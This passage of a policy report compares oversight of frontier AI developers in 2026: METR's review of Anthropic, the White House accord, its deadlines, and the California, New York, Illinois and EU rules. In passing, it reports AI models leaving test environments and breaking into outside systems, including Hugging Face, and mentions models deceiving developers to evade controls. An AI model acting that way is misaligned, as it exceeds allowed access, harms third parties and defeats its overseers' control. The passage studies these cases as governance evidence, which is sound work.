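| Who picks the reviewers? | The UN climate secretariat, from a roster of nominated experts | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What may they see? | The government's report and its answers to questions | The unredacted report, some internal evidence and answers from staff | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors can see |
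| What does the public get? | The full review, without confidential information | The full review, without the checklist answers | The main conclusions, without most of the strongest evidence |
| Can the reviewed party veto the review? | No, but it can comment on a draft | Anthropic could review the text before publication and made no changes | No, but it can require some redactions |

METR's staff have far more access than Paris Agreement reviewers, who can't move freely around an environment ministry and talk to anyone they choose. But Anthropic invited METR and could invite a different reviewer next time, whereas governments can't choose their review teams. This is another reason for an independent body to assign the evaluators, even if companies would trust them less at first.

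Anthropic's right to review METR's text before publication mattered less in 2025 than it might have. METR understood that Anthropic would use the right only to prevent leaks, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But that understanding was informal, so the new rule against vetoes is an improvement.

Redactions also do more damage in AI than confidentiality does in climate review. Anyone who doubts a review of Britain's inventory can redo the calculation from the emissions tables, whereas readers who doubted METR's conclusion in November could only decide whether to trust METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that outsiders can't examine. Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' claims, because companies rarely make claims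 precise enough to verify and nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

A second team of evaluators could make redactions less harmful by reading the unredacted assessment and publishing whether it agreed. The forum's idea of a time limit could also help if it applied to the redactions themselves. A training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in two years, and Anthropic could then release the evidence without helping rivals much. Someone outside the company should decide when the evidence can be released, because Anthropic would have little reason to hurry if it made the company look bad.

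## The 2026 White House accord and the laws around it

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it. In September 2026, Anthropic and five other companies each promised the White House that they would bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. No law makes that promise binding. But California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that cover safety frameworks, and a company can now be fined for breaking its own rules.

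### What the six companies signed

President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September. News reports give it two names. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Both describe the same signatories, four promises and White House meeting, so they refer to one document.

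The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. **Internal controls:** each company will "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models (alignment means whether a model behaves as its developer intends). The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
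2. **Internal checking team:** this team makes sure that the controls "are operating as intended" and that staff fix any problems.
3. **Outside check:** the company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who also assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight:** an "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

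The clause about hacking came after several incidents. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

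Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 White House commitments but are not among the six. The new accord also has nothing like the 2023 promise to report publicly on what models can do. Its main addition is that someone outside the company must check whether the safeguards work.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. SpaceX took part instead of xAI, which it now owns.

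| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for its internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

An outsider could check most of these by asking each company for a name, a document or a date. That is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no deadlines. The last item is weaker than the rest, because a company that held no board meeting could say it had aimed to hold one.

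Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any standards to audit against. An auditor who starts early could help a company write better standards, but would then be checking its own advice. The board committees may also meet before the auditors have found anything, and would then review compliance based mainly on what the company's own staff tell them.

### What the accord leaves undefined

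Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the signatories never defined who is qualified to do the outside assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, and stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring such firms more work. Fortune's introduction to the article discloses this. The gaps are nevertheless visible in the accord's wording.

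The auditor's task is also unclear. In September the companies said the auditor would assess whether their controls worked. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the auditor would help "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. The controls must cover "critical areas", but nobody has fully defined those, according to a December 2026 report on the Chinese news site Ifeng.

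Suppose one company hires a consultant for two weeks to read its policies and interview four managers, while another gives a team of specialists a year to attack its monitoring systems and inspect its training records. Both have hired an external auditor by 31 December, but the first company would struggle to reach even the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

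Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The companies also did not promise to publish the results, since the accord has the auditor report to the board committee. A company could receive a damaging audit in 2027, dispute it with the auditor until 2028, and never tell the public about it.

None of the four layers mentions the companies' safety frameworks. An auditor could confirm that every control works as intended without checking whether the company had kept its published promises, unless the company made that part of the audit. The companies presumably choose and pay their auditors, as projects did in the carbon markets.

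### Supporters and critics

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has argued for slowing frontier development, both told reporters that the accord was "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

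Critics object that the companies still supervise themselves. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) argues that they can still decide how much oversight they get and what it covers. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) adds that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish anyone. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

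Trump's reason for relying on the companies was that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. It is difficult, but METR's staff found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks. The accord's third layer also depends on outsiders being able to do useful work.

The critics are right about the accord's text, and the December deadlines don't fix the problems they raise. But the accord could be useful if it gets auditors into companies that have never had them. Whether it does will depend on details the companies haven't announced, above all how much the auditors will be allowed to see.

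### California makes companies keep their own rules

A voluntary promise leaves a company free to stay silent, change its mind or ignore what it said. A law can remove any of these freedoms and still let the company decide what to promise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) restricts all three to some extent.

The law has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about three times the total in the earlier training example. Each of these developers must:

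- publish a safety framework and follow it
- review the framework every year, and publish any significant change, with reasons, within 30 days
- publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses in-house
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

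Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers and forbids companies from making materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its framework.

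The framework must cover subjects such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and the use of outside evaluators. But the company sets its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses one, and no official has to approve these choices.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims.

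According to the report, the law is a first step, and California still has to strengthen the "verify" part. The state needs better ways to evaluate companies and enough information about serious incidents, and it must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials have not yet decided how detailed frameworks should be or how to sort through incident reports. The contributors know the field well, but some now have a stake in it. One has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the office that receives California's incident reports.

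The law's definitions help explain the worry about incidents. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model breaking into a company's website without hurting anyone may fit neither description. Some of the hacking incidents that led to the White House accord might therefore not have required a report.

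SB 53 is already part of one court case, which Duball describes. After OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, lawyers filed a class action in San Francisco. They allege a breach of California's computer fraud law and invoke SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the models acted on their own. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, but the case suggests that private lawyers may find other uses for the law.

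### New York's deadlines and Illinois's audits

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California's law with those of New York and Illinois because all three concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the state has already opened registration for them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be dedicated to overseeing the companies.

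The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audit requirement may be the most important of the state rules, because an auditor will have to examine each company every year even if nobody has complained. Its value will depend on questions that the White House accord leaves open, especially what makes an auditor independent and how much evidence the auditor sees.

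All three laws could be short-lived. Congress has already tried to override state AI rules, and Trump opposes new federal legislation. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, the states have a moral duty to protect their citizens. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, Americans would be left mainly with the accord and ordinary lawsuits.

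### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the law behind it, the AI Act, is binding. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model in the earlier training example would therefore come under the European rules but fall below California's threshold.

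A company has the same legal duties under the Act whether or not it signs the code, but a signatory can use the code to show that it complies, while other companies must show this another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework, follows it and sends it to the European Commission's AI Office. It also sends a report on each model, normally by the day of release, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It should also use independent outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or it can't find qualified evaluators. Alan Chan of GovAI adds that signatories must describe how they intend the model to behave.

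These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European regulator sees more than the public does, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. California relies more on publication, so journalists and researchers there can look for broken promises themselves.

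### Compulsory reports on voluntary promises

Like the Paris Agreement, the American state laws leave most of the content of a promise to whoever makes it but require reporting. California's rules apply to large developers whether or not they sign anything.

California's law goes further than the Paris Agreement in one respect. A government that reports honestly can miss its climate target without breaking the agreement, but a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise. A company could replace "we will commission outside tests before every release" with "we expect to consult outside testers where appropriate", which would be almost impossible to violate. If California accepts frameworks this vague, requiring developers to follow them will have little effect.

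In other respects, California's SB 53 requires less than the Paris Agreement. It doesn't require an expert review of each company's reports. Illinois's audits will be closer to the Paris model, though auditors hired by the companies would be less independent than a team chosen by the UN climate secretariat. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the Paris rule against weaker pledges, so a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes and explains the change.

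The European rules leave companies less freedom. Signatories choose their own thresholds, but the AI Office can decide that a company has not done enough to reduce a risk. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement are not allowed to make that kind of judgment about a country's pledge.

### If a company broke its own framework

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue promises in its framework that outside testers will attack the final version of every model's biological safeguards before release. In March 2028 it is behind schedule and releases a model without the test, but nobody is hurt. The company has signed both the accord and the European code, and all the laws above apply to it.

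| Instrument | How the breach might come to light | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The internal team or auditor notices, if its task includes the framework | The board committee tells managers to fix it; no penalty |
| California's SB 53 | The company's release report, an employee or a state investigation | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company's published documents or questions from the state's AI office | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
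| Illinois's SB 315 | The yearly audit, perhaps months after release | A record of the breach by someone outside the company |
| EU code and AI Act | The model report sent to the AI Office | Demands for information, tests of the model, an order to restrict or withdraw it, or a fine of up to $600 million |

Under the accord alone, the public might never learn that a company had skipped a test. The deadlines for incident reports wouldn't help, because a skipped test is not an incident. Outsiders would have the best chance of finding out from the report that California requires at release. If the company left the test out of the report, a careful reader could compare the report with the framework and ask why. If the company falsely claimed to have done the test, it would have broken the law a second time, and any employee who knew the truth could expose it.

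The American fines are small for a company of this size. It earns $1 million about every 26 minutes:

$20 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ $38,000 a minute

If the test would have delayed the release by a week, skipping it and paying the fine could easily be cheaper than the delay. The attorney general might count several violations, and a public lawsuit could drive away customers, which adds to the deterrent. Only the European penalty is large enough to matter by itself, and the Commission has had the power to impose it for just four months. An order to withdraw the model could be worse for the company than any of the fines.

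The company could also avoid most of this by changing "will" to "may" in its framework the day before the release. It would then have followed the version in force, and California would give it 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so outsiders reading the framework on release day could still see the old promise. The European code is stricter. The company would have to send the new text to the AI Office within five business days and could still face questions about whether the untested safeguards were good enough. The accord has no rule about such changes. The 90-day waiting period suggested earlier would prevent them from being made at the last minute.
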